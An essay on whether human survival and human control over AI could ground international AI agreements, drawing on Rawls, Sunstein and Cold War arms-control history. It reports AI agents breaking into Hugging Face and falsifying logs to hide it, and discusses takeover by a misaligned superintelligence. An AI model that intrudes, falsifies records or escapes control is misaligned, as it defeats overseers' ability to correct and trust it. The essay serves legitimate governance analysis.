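# Human survival and human control as a minimal basis for agreement between people and states with different values

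## What a survival minimum is and why it is proposed

People and governments disagree about justice, religion, the right form of government and whether new technology does more good than harm, but they still need some common rules for a technology that could harm all of them. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be such a technology. Some researchers and politicians fear that advanced AI systems could kill everyone or permanently escape the control of the people who built them, and either disaster would spread beyond the country where it began. One response is a *survival minimum*, an agreed standard that requires only that humanity not go extinct and not permanently lose control of its AI systems. Parties can accept this standard while still disagreeing about everything else.

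The leaders of the United States, Canada and China disagree about whether international rules on AI should exist at all. At the summit of Pacific-rim economies in Shenzhen in November 2026, US President Donald Trump rejected any international regulation that would "control and stifle" AI, which he thought almost entirely good, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an enormous risk. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had asked that summer for AI to always stay under human control, and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep it there. Yet Trump also said that leaders must manage the technology's "bad elements" very carefully, and it is hard to imagine any of the three defending an AI system that nobody could stop. Proponents of a survival minimum want to build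 on this apparent common ground.

Proponents think survival can serve as a basis for agreement because it is a *thin aim*, one that leaves open what a good life or a good society is, so people with rival views can share it. It is also an all-purpose good, since people mostly need to be alive and in control of their tools to get whatever else they want. The threat to survival is fairly concrete compared with other global dangers, and few people dispute that survival matters.

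### The argument in four premises

The claim is that this minimal aim could support a policy or an international red line, which is a use or behaviour of AI that the parties rule out whatever the benefit. This claim depends on four premises.

1. The aim is thin. A party can hold it without accepting anyone else's picture of a good society. The premise fails if "survival" or "control" brings a particular ideology in with it, so the steps that test it are deciding what the minimum covers and checking the survival framing for hidden commitments.
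2. Each party has its own reason to want it. Testing this means looking for such a reason inside each major value system, and then answering the people who reject human survival or human control as a goal.
3. Negotiators can turn the aim into rules without reopening the deeper disagreement. The strain comes when they have to settle how much risk is acceptable and when they have to find wording for "loss of control" and "catastrophic harm".
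4. The parties will act on it even when that costs them something. The evidence here is the record of Cold War rivals, the incentives that an agreement gives each side to keep it, and what governments have actually agreed on AI since 2023.

Someone can accept some of the premises without accepting the others. Nearly every smoker wants to live and has good personal reasons for it, but we can infer little from that about whether he will quit. Similarly, someone can accept premises 1 and 2 in full and still doubt that a treaty will follow. Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension. More parties can share a narrower aim, but it gives less guidance to an official who has to decide whether a company may switch on a particular system.

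### Three ways to agree without agreeing on values

Political philosophers and lawyers have worked on a domestic version of this problem for decades. The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy can hold together from one generation to the next when its citizens have irreconcilable religious and moral outlooks. Rawls (1987) distinguished two answers in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*. In an *overlapping consensus*, people support the same principle, each on moral grounds drawn from their own world view. A *modus vivendi* is a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power and interests favours it.

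A block of flats, for example, may have a rule against loud music after ten at night. One resident keeps it because her faith teaches consideration for neighbours, and another because he believes everybody has a right to sleep. They have an overlapping consensus, and either would keep the rule even with enough votes on the residents' committee to abolish it. Two men on the floor above, who detest each other, have only a modus vivendi. Each keeps quiet after ten for fear of the other's loudspeakers, so when one soundproofs his bedroom, he starts playing music the same week.

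Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi by asking whether support would survive a shift in power. His historical example is religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true faith and repress heresy, so toleration would have ended as soon as either side became dominant. His standard case of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two rival states. Each state makes sure that neither would gain by breaking the terms, but each is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

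On that account, a modus vivendi is the default expectation for any AI agreement between the United States and China. Rawls designed the alternative for constitutional democracies, whose citizens can draw on a common stock of political ideas built up over three centuries, and he left relations between states for later work. The United States and China have no comparable stock. Their common ground looks more like what Rawls found in the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people in a society torn by sects and factions shared only a fear of death and a desire for a comfortable life. Rawls thought that a consensus based only on such interests was bound to be fragile.

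Survival might be an exception. A country's interest in a trade deal changes over time, but its interest in not being annihilated does not weaken when it gains an advantage over a rival. This is a reason for a survival minimum, although it supports the aim better than it supports any given rule. A government that takes the lead in AI will want to survive as much as before, but it may conclude that it can manage its own systems safely and that the rule now only slows it down.

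Rawls added a condition that bears on premise 3. He called agreement on a principle of justice "worthless" unless people also agree on methods of enquiry and rules for weighing evidence. Two governments could both sincerely oppose AI that threatens humanity and still have no agreed way to find out whether a particular system does.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein started from the opposite end, with what he called *incompletely theorized agreement*, which is agreement on a rule, or on the outcome of a case, without agreement on the reason for it. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) uses the speed limit as an everyday example. People can accept that a limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that the driver Jones has broken it, without sharing a theory of criminal punishment, or even having one. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal ideas, sums up the intuition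 common to Rawls and Sunstein as advice to "go shallow" when people cannot agree on deep questions.

Rawls and Sunstein look for agreement at different levels, though. Rawls hoped that people who disagree about particular cases could agree on abstract principles, while Sunstein was more interested in people who disagree about principles but agree on cases. Sunstein also recognized the opposite pattern, in which everyone accepts that murder is wrong but people are divided on abortion. Similarly, legislators agree that a regulation must be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and leave the hard part to officials who were not part of the agreement. "Nobody may let AI destroy humanity" is plainly an agreement of this kind. To work as a red line, it would have to become something closer to a speed limit, with a number or a test that both sides can interpret the same way.

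Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to campaign together with those who worry about far more powerful future systems. They argued that such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute looks intractable for now and the practical problem is urgent. They also described its drawbacks. Because the parties never examine where they differ, nobody knows which future question will break the agreement. It is a stopgap, and by cutting off debate it may commit everyone to a policy that longer discussion would have improved. The parties can also settle on a slogan about responsible AI development when they needed something like a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas regarded that last result as the worst of both worlds, since the parties stop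 discussing their principles and still get no workable policy.

Their case concerns researchers who broadly wish one another well, so it is weak evidence about rival powers, although they count the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among this method's achievements. They also concede that they assume AI issues are urgent. With a survival minimum, that assumption is in dispute, and a government that thinks talk of extinction is exaggerated has no motive to skip the argument about reasons.

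### Wong's case for China and the United States

Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, made the argument for China and the U.S., the two leading AI powers, in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (June 2026). He began with *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually want or need. He described a chatbot that is trained to make its user happier and learns to flatter. People may disagree about what went wrong. Some might say the chatbot produced the wrong kind of happiness, and others that happiness built on falsehoods does not last. But Wong wrote that all accounts of alignment have "one point of commonality", since they all treat an AI agent that threatens the continued existence of the human species as deeply undesirable. He also claimed that nearly everyone agrees such agents will appear if people do not align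 AI systems or at least prevent the most dangerous failures.

He then made three proposals. A joint committee of officials and outside experts would draw up and regularly update indicators of how much existential risk a given model poses, with guidelines for testing whether AI agents seek power or act against humans. The two governments would work together to track and neutralise dangerous AI agents spread by terrorists and other malicious third parties. Universities in both countries would study the risks jointly, and more openly than they do now. Wong ended "cautiously hopeful". In September the governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

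The committee is the strongest of the three proposals because it would provide a shared way to judge the evidence, which Rawls thought indispensable. The proposals give less support to premise 4, because none of them would require either government to give up a capability it wants. Pursuing third parties puts neither power at much of a disadvantage against the other.

The argument also has a gap, because Wong found his common point among theories of alignment, and agreement among theories does not show that governments would agree. A government may accept that extinction would be terrible but still think that a rival's lead in AI is the more likely cause of disaster. Wong's definition of existential risk also includes anything that could "permanently thwart our long-term potential", as well as extinction. A Confucian, a libertarian and a Catholic will each understand that potential differently,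 so the definition brings back the disagreement that the minimum was meant to avoid.

### A sample clause and its four disputed phrases

This invented clause illustrates the drafting problem: "No state will permit an AI system that could cause human extinction or escape human control." Four of its phrases would cause disputes as soon as anyone tried to apply it, even though it sounds like something any government could sign.

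The phrase "no state will permit" can be read in at least three ways. The narrowest is that governments must not build such systems themselves. That would not cover a 2026 incident in which, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 AI agents built with a private company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If "permit" includes failing to stop a company, each government needs domestic law to back its promise. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that even a simple hotline for AI incidents would first require both countries to make their major AI companies report them. Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation" suggests how Washington might receive a treaty that dictated such laws. The third reading obliges signatories to stop everyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*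 (2025), a treaty proposal, envisages that the United States and China would bring other AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work, which a state that had not signed would call coercion.

The word "could" leaves open how likely the outcome must be. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, has put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to Wong. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, cited in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The treaty proposal rests on the view that even 10% is unacceptable and out of line with how people manage other risks, but a government that expected large benefits from AI might accept several per cent. These estimates are also for AI as a whole, whereas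 the clause concerns "an AI system". An inspector would need a probability for one particular model, and there is no agreed way to estimate it. Read literally, "could" covers any chance above zero, which might ban every advanced system. Causation is also unclear, since a race to build AI might set off a war between great powers without any system misbehaving.

"Human extinction" seems the firmest of the four phrases, but it leaves a lot out. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would not count. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, takes all power from humanity and keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. That would not be extinction either, so a party who wants the clause to forbid it has to rely on the last phrase.

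"Escape human control" has at least three readings. The agents that entered Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, and on a broad reading they had already escaped. On a stricter reading, an AI system has escaped only when humans can no longer direct, correct or shut it down. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, meant something much narrower by control. In November 2026, he reported an understanding between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was thinking of who runs society when he wrote that he could hardly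 imagine humanity keeping control alongside an AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. A state could involve a person in every launch decision, as Bessent described, and still lose control in the sense that worried Wang.

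## What Cold War rivals agreed on because both wanted to survive

The Cold War offers the best precedent for agreement based on a shared wish to survive. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about nearly everything, but each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, and between 1963 and 1985 they reached a series of agreements that their leaders defended as steps away from annihilation. Some lasted for decades and others failed. Historians dispute how much the wish to survive motivated any of them.

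### The appeal to survival, 1955–1963

Scientists appealed to a shared interest in survival before governments did. In July 1955, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, signed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It asked readers to set aside their feelings about communism and to think as members of a species "whose disappearance none of us can desire". The signatories tried to avoid any word that would please one side more than the other. Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement that grew out of the manifesto, publishes the text.

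Two of the eleven signatories of the 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto insisted on footnotes stating their reservations. Where the text asked whether mankind would renounce war, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, wanted to add "as a means of settling differences between States", which would presumably have left room for revolutions. He also wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be agreed by everyone. The American geneticist Hermann Muller accepted a reduction of armaments only if it covered all weapons in a balanced way, probably because a ban on nuclear weapons alone would have favoured the larger Soviet army. All eleven wanted humanity to survive, but they disagreed along East-West lines about how to achieve this.

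The signatories wanted governments to renounce war itself, because they expected both sides to start building hydrogen bombs again as soon as a war broke out, even if the bombs had been banned. They welcomed arms agreements only as a first step. Governments instead kept the option of war and looked for particular dangers that they could reduce together.

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin supplied the theory for this in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist blog, quotes their premise that relations with a potential enemy are "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Jervis pointed out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things. The new claim was that they had common interests in military policy, where most people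 thought the conflict was sharpest.

The claim depends on the fear of surprise attack. If whichever side strikes first can destroy most of the other's missiles, and both think war is likely, even a government that wants peace may attack because it expects to be attacked if it waits. The other side sees it preparing and gets ready to strike too. Each government is therefore safer if the other's missiles can survive a first strike, since neither then has any reason to hurry. This requires no trust or shared values. It does not even require fewer weapons, as the abstract of *The Future of Arms Control* acknowledges.

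However, a state can also exploit a shared danger to put pressure on its rival. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, Schelling advised President John F. Kennedy in a memo that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the risk for the Soviet Union, whatever the military value of the target. Gavin (2026) writes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that this meant being ready to fire a nuclear weapon at Soviet territory as a demonstration. Gavin finds little in the memo that would have made anyone safer, and thinks early strategists never reconciled wanting to remove the risk of war with wanting to exploit it. A government that believes its rival is terrified of losing control of AI might likewise be tempted to exploit that fear.

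The best-known appeal to common survival is Kennedy's (1963) *American University Commencement Address*, given eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy called communism "profoundly repugnant" and did not ask Americans to change their minds about it. He argued that a total war would take only 24 hours to destroy everything both countries had built, and that the most basic link between their people was that they shared a planet and were all mortal. He said that even the most hostile nations would keep treaty obligations that were in their own interest, and only those. In Rawls's terms, Kennedy was offering a modus vivendi.

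### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

The hotline was the easiest agreement to reach, and neither side gave up anything for it. Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis, and Kennedy supported a direct line between Moscow and Washington in his speech. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a teletype link, which operators checked with regular test messages. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

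The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Kennedy had hoped to ban all tests, but small underground explosions are hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted about seven a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow would accept no more than three. The partial ban avoided the problem because explosions above ground release radioactive debris that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

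The signatories gave up little under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. According to Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. But radioactive fallout dropped sharply, and neither returned to testing in the open air.

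The treaty also had a political purpose that its text did not mention. Moscow feared a West German bomb, and Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, thought the Soviet Union might treat a West German move towards one as a cause for war. Any country that signed the ban would find it much harder to develop a weapon, so West Germany's signature helped to settle whether it would build one. Cameron describes an implicit bargain in which the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone and West Germany would stay non-nuclear. The United States agreed to keep a large force in West Germany, and West Germany would have put that protection at risk by building a bomb.

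The treaty's main obligation is a useful comparison for people drafting an AI agreement because it is close to the sample clause's "no state will permit". Each party promised not to carry out the banned explosions itself, and to prohibit and prevent them anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The wording caused little trouble in 1963 because no private company was testing nuclear weapons and everybody knew what an explosion was.

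### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

McNamara estimated that, besides West Germany, as many as seven countries could soon acquire nuclear weapons: China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and further Chinese tests and signs that India was also moving toward a bomb helped convince both superpowers to compromise in 1966. The United States quietly dropped a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet. The Soviet Union stopped demanding an explicit ban on NATO's arrangements for allied forces to deliver American bombs in wartime. The negotiators loosened the treaty's language so that those arrangements could continue. This was an example of constructive ambiguity, which is deliberately vague wording that lets parties sign the same text while reading it differently.

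Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The second promise was much weaker, and Cameron stresses that the text set no specific steps for reducing arsenals and did not oblige anyone to conclude an agreement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that non-nuclear members do not divert material from civilian reactors to weapons, but the nuclear powers have no equivalent obligation to open their military sites. Most governments accepted this unequal deal because they thought a world with fewer nuclear states would be safer for them too.

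India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France and China stayed out for decades. Of McNamara's seven candidates, four built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own and Israel has never confirmed having any. Japan, Australia and Sweden did not, and neither did West Germany. American security guarantees also reduced the demand for national arsenals, so the treaty was not the only reason. Even so, the treaty is the best Cold War evidence that an agreement between two rivals can spread to most of the world.

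### The arms and naval agreements of 1972

In Moscow in May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements on strategic weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites, so that neither could protect its whole country and expect to escape retaliation. A five-year Interim Agreement froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and also capped launchers on submarines. The US gave up a lead in missile defence technology, and the Soviet Union gave up further growth in its launcher numbers.

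Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each used their own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. This worked because silos and large radars are hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar under construction at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The satellites could not prevent the violation, but they gave the United States evidence to support its complaint.

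The agreements moved the arms race into areas they did not cover. The Nixon administration conceded a Soviet lead in launchers but expected to keep its lead in warheads, because a single missile could carry several, each aimed at a different target. Gavin argues that the two countries then started a far more expensive race in accuracy, stealth and speed, which may have been more dangerous than the race in numbers. Cameron does not dispute that the technological race continued, but he thinks the new American weapons reassured allies that the United States would still defend them, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs.

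The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two governments signed at the same summit, had a much narrower purpose. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely, sometimes colliding, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. Neither navy had to give up any ships, but the agreement required crews to keep a safe distance and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. The two navies reported incidents through naval attachés and met regularly to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

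The naval rules outlived the Soviet Union because reckless seamanship never became useful to either side. But the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against missiles from smaller states. It wanted to survive as much as it had in 1972, but it no longer thought the treaty helped.

### The Basic Principles and the 1985 pledge

Three days after the arms agreements, Nixon and Brezhnev signed twelve principles for relations between their countries (full text in the American Presidency Project's *Basic Principles of Relations*). The two leaders declared that in the nuclear age there was no alternative to "peaceful coexistence", promised to do their utmost to prevent nuclear war, and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with that goal. They did not define either phrase or say who would judge whether one of them had broken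 the promise.

The phrase "peaceful coexistence" came from Soviet doctrine. According to the American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* entry on the declaration, Moscow drafted the text and Washington accepted it without significant changes. Arbatov, director of the Soviet institute that studied the United States, explained Moscow's reading openly in *On Soviet-American Relations* (1973). He quoted Brezhnev's view that the struggle between capitalism and socialism would continue in economics, politics and ideology, and that the aim was to steer it away from war. Arbatov took the promise about unilateral advantage as an American retreat from the search for military superiority.

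Many Americans expected the Soviet Union to stop expanding its influence as well. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente*, which is conservative and openly partisan, complained that Soviet influence had spread alarmingly in President Jimmy Carter's first year and a half, citing the pro-Soviet governments of Angola and Mozambique. The Soviets saw helping those governments as compatible with everything Brezhnev had signed, but the Americans saw it as the kind of gain he had promised not to seek.

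This failure counts more against some parts of the declaration than others. Arbatov wrote that only madmen in the United States could still hope to start a nuclear war and avoid destruction, and no American administration would have disagreed. The two governments shared the narrow aim of avoiding nuclear war but disagreed about the broader promise to behave with restraint, which each had interpreted through its own view of history. That supports keeping a survival minimum narrow. The phrase "human control" in the sample clause is just as open to rival readings and could lead to the same kind of dispute.

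President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev kept closer to the narrow aim of survival when they met in Geneva in November 1985. Their joint statement declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and they promised not to seek military superiority (Reagan Library, 1985). Neither side gave up any weapons, and there was nothing to inspect. At home, Gorbachev emphasised the sentence about nuclear war and played down their quarrel over Reagan's planned space-based missile defences, while Reagan claimed victory for refusing to give those defences up (National Security Archive, 2005).

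The sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" outlasted the rest of the statement. Reagan and Gorbachev repeated it at their Washington summit in December 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*. They also signed a treaty there that abolished a whole class of missiles and let each country inspect the other's bases. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the sentence in June 2021, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Eight months later, Putin ordered his invasion of Ukraine and put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert.

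It is hard to say what the 1985 pledge itself achieved. Jervis credits the arms control successes of the Gorbachev years mainly to political change inside the Soviet Union, and less to clever ideas or shifts in the balance of power. On this view, the pledge was more a sign of better relations than a cause of them.

### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States abandoned biological weapons in 1969, when Nixon decided that they had little military value. In 1972 the superpowers and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling them. A germ that spreads from person to person may come back to infect the country that released it, so here, if anywhere, a shared interest in survival should have been enough to make both sides keep to the ban.

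The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Much of the work took place in nominally civilian institutes, where thousands of scientists studied anthrax, smallpox and plague. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a military source but could not prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the outbreak's military origin only in 1992.

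The convention provided for no inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Satellites were little help because a vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory. Soviet scientists who later defected said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without a way to check, that belief was enough to justify the Soviet programme to the people working on it.

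The programme also shows how a government can value survival and still risk it. Soviet leaders did not want to start a plague that would ktheir own people. They presumably thought that their scientists could contain the germs and that the weapons might be useful one day. An AI company or a government could easily reason the same way about a dangerous system it believes it can control.

### China's refusal of the test ban

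China rejected the appeal to survival much more dramatically. At a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, Mao Zedong said that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. This horrified some of the foreign communists in his audience. When the superpowers and Britain agreed on the test ban in 1963, China denounced it as a fraud and demanded the complete abolition of nuclear weapons.

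Mao may have meant what he said, but he also had a good reason to sound fearless. China had no bomb in 1957, and the United States could have intimidated it more easily if it had seemed terrified of nuclear war. China's later behaviour was cautious. On the day of its first test in 1964 it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and Gavin notes that it seemed fairly relaxed for decades about facing two rivals with far larger arsenals. Mao thought that humanity would survive a nuclear war, and he did not claim that its extinction would be acceptable. He was prepared, or claimed to be, to accept appalling losses for a socialist world, and a clause that mentions only extinction does not rule that out.

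China's objection to the test ban treaty made sense even for a government that cared about survival, because Beijing could reasonably conclude that the superpowers were protecting their own position as well as the planet. The ban would have stopped China from testing a bomb in the atmosphere just as it was about to do so, while the countries that already had bombs could continue testing underground. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described a Chinese bomb as the greatest single threat to the status quo, and American officials considered a preventive strike but rejected it.

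### Parity, cost and keeping others out

Cameron extends that suspicion into an alternative history of arms control, in which the superpowers used agreements to contain three threats to their dominance: the German question, the spread of nuclear weapons, and growing resistance at home and among allies to the cost of the Cold War. He cites the scholar Hedley Bull, who observed at the time that the treaties served the superpowers' joint interest in preserving the existing distribution of power.

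The evidence is strongest for 1972. The Soviet Union had been building missiles rapidly and was catching up with the United States. Nixon wanted new weapons to bargain with, but the Vietnam War had turned much of Congress against military spending, and the Senate approved money for his missile defence system by a single vote in August 1969. By late 1970 he also needed a diplomatic success. Gavin adds that Nixon privately wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the theory that mutual vulnerability made both countries safer, though he publicly defended the agreements as a way of reducing fear. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Moscow hoped to turn its growing military power into diplomatic prestige.

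The timing also suggests that a shared interest in survival doesn't fully explain why the superpowers reached agreements. Both knew by the mid-1950s that a nuclear war could destroy them. But in 1955 Khrushchev rejected Open Skies, Eisenhower's proposal that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air. Both countries stopped nuclear testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed it in 1961. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research organisation CNA, treats Open Skies as a failure and the moratorium as a partial success that then failed. The interest in survival was much the same in 1955, 1961 and 1963, so something else must help to explain why the 1963 attempt succeeded.

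The alternative explanation has limits too. Parity cannot explain the 1963 agreements, because the United States still had a large nuclear advantage then. Gavin uses the same fact to argue that relations improved when the two sides settled their dispute over Germany, and got worse after they reached parity in the 1970s. The hotline and the naval rules excluded nobody, saved no money, and gave neither side more power, so fear of an accidental war is the most natural explanation for both.

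Keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons was partly about survival. American officials worried that a regional nuclear war involving a Soviet ally could draw in both superpowers, and that Moscow might attack West Germany to stop it from getting the bomb. Cameron himself describes arms control as part of a strategy for preventing war. Most likely, the fear of annihilation gave the superpowers a permanent reason to talk, while money, elections and power determined what they signed and when.

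### When shared survival produced restraint, and how AI differs

The rivals' shared interest in survival restrained them most reliably when a rule was narrow and violations were easy to see. An explosion in the atmosphere, a missile silo or a warship on a collision course is hard to dispute. Violations of AI rules would be harder to see, as they were with biological weapons. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the system inside is helping to design medicines or learning to evade its operators. AI systems are also harder to count, since anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy it, and developers can improve a system without constructing a new building. The superpowers had trouble even with missiles, because a limit on launchers encouraged them to put more warheads on each missile.

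The agreements were also easier to accept because they left each side free to pursue most of what it valued. The test ban allowed underground tests, and the 1972 agreements allowed better missiles. Nuclear explosions also had almost no commercial use, so no industry lost a market when they moved underground. By contrast, an AI system capable enough to be dangerous may also be one that a company expects to earn billions from. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent because it separated civilian reactors from weapons. But it did so by tracking uranium and plutonium, and AI has no obvious equivalent that is as easy to weigh and seal.

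The superpowers could also keep their promises by giving orders to their own armed forces. But private companies build most advanced AI, often with staff and customers in several countries, so a president who signed the sample clause would first have to make them comply, possibly in court. This might be easier for governments that already direct their technology companies, though their rivals would then doubt that the companies were independent enough to report a breach.

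Political disputes mattered as much as the weapons. Gavin concludes that the superpowers had to reach a political accommodation before they could limit military technology. He applies the lesson to AI, and thinks the United States and China may share an interest in avoiding instability between themselves and in controlling the spread of new weapons to others. If he is right, a dispute such as the one over Taiwan could determine whether an AI agreement succeeds, however well drafted it is. The hotline and the naval rules suggest a partial exception for measures that only prevent accidents.

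Finally, the superpowers had evidence of what they were trying to avoid. Hiroshima had shown what a single bomb could do, and a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954 had spread radioactive dust over a Japanese fishing crew. Cameron writes that the Cuban crisis then convinced Khrushchev he had nothing more to gain from confrontation. AI has produced alarming incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but no catastrophe on that scale, so a government can still believe that the danger is imaginary. Freedman writes that rivals might reach an agreement during a crisis or negotiate one beforehand, and that the first may come too late. That risk is greater with AI if the crisis is a system that humans can no longer shut down, because an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind the system.

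## Deciding what the minimum covers

The Cold War rules that lasted were narrow, so people drafting a survival minimum have to decide how much it should forbid before they argue about wording. The weakest standard would require only that intelligent life of some kind survives. Progressively stricter standards would forbid human extinction, then the permanent loss of human control over AI, then any global catastrophe, and finally the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Each stricter standard loses some supporters and can also make a breach harder to recognise. The table shows how each standard would treat four possible outcomes.

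| Standard | AI kills everyone and founds a lasting civilisation | AI takes power but keeps some people alive | An AI-designed plague kills nine in ten, and the survivors rebuild | People live contentedly and indefinitely with roughly today's technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction of intelligent life | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No human extinction | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
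| No extinction and no permanent loss of human control | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| No global catastrophe | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No permanent loss of humanity's potential | Depends on what the AI is like | Usually forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

The top standard does not simply extend the others, because it allows a plague that people recover from but rules out a peaceful world that has stopped inventing things.

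### Intelligent life or human beings

Among definitions of existential catastrophe based on extinction, the philosopher Greaves (2023) prefers one that refers to "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" rather than to the human species. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, she reasons that the species will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and that before then its descendants may evolve into a different species, which need not worry anyone. She thinks humans are special because of their intelligence and their unusually high capacity for well-being, so their replacement by other beings with both qualities, including AI systems that people had built, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

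Greaves was clarifying a term for moral philosophy, and her definition would make a poor treaty. Successionists, who would accept AI systems replacing humanity, could sign it, but most other people would get nothing from it. It would allow an AI system to kill them all if the system was intelligent and enjoyed its existence afterwards, and it is hard to imagine a government defending those terms to voters. Nobody could reliably check whether the system enjoyed its existence, either. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes a future in which machines replace biological intelligence but have no conscious experience, so that there is great wealth and arguably nobody to enjoy it. From the outside, that world might look just like a flourishing one.

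The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, chose human extinction instead as a focus for technical research. They preferred it to global catastrophes in general for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They thought that discussing every kind of future AI catastrophe involved a lot of speculation, and that computer scientists would have a more focused discussion about one concrete outcome that nearly everybody considers important. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, also liked extinction as a natural dividing line, and recommended the phrase "extinction risk" where it is adequate, because everyone understands it. Their shared judgement that human survival is easy to agree on is plausible, but none of them was writing about governments, so it is only indirect evidence about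 what states will sign.

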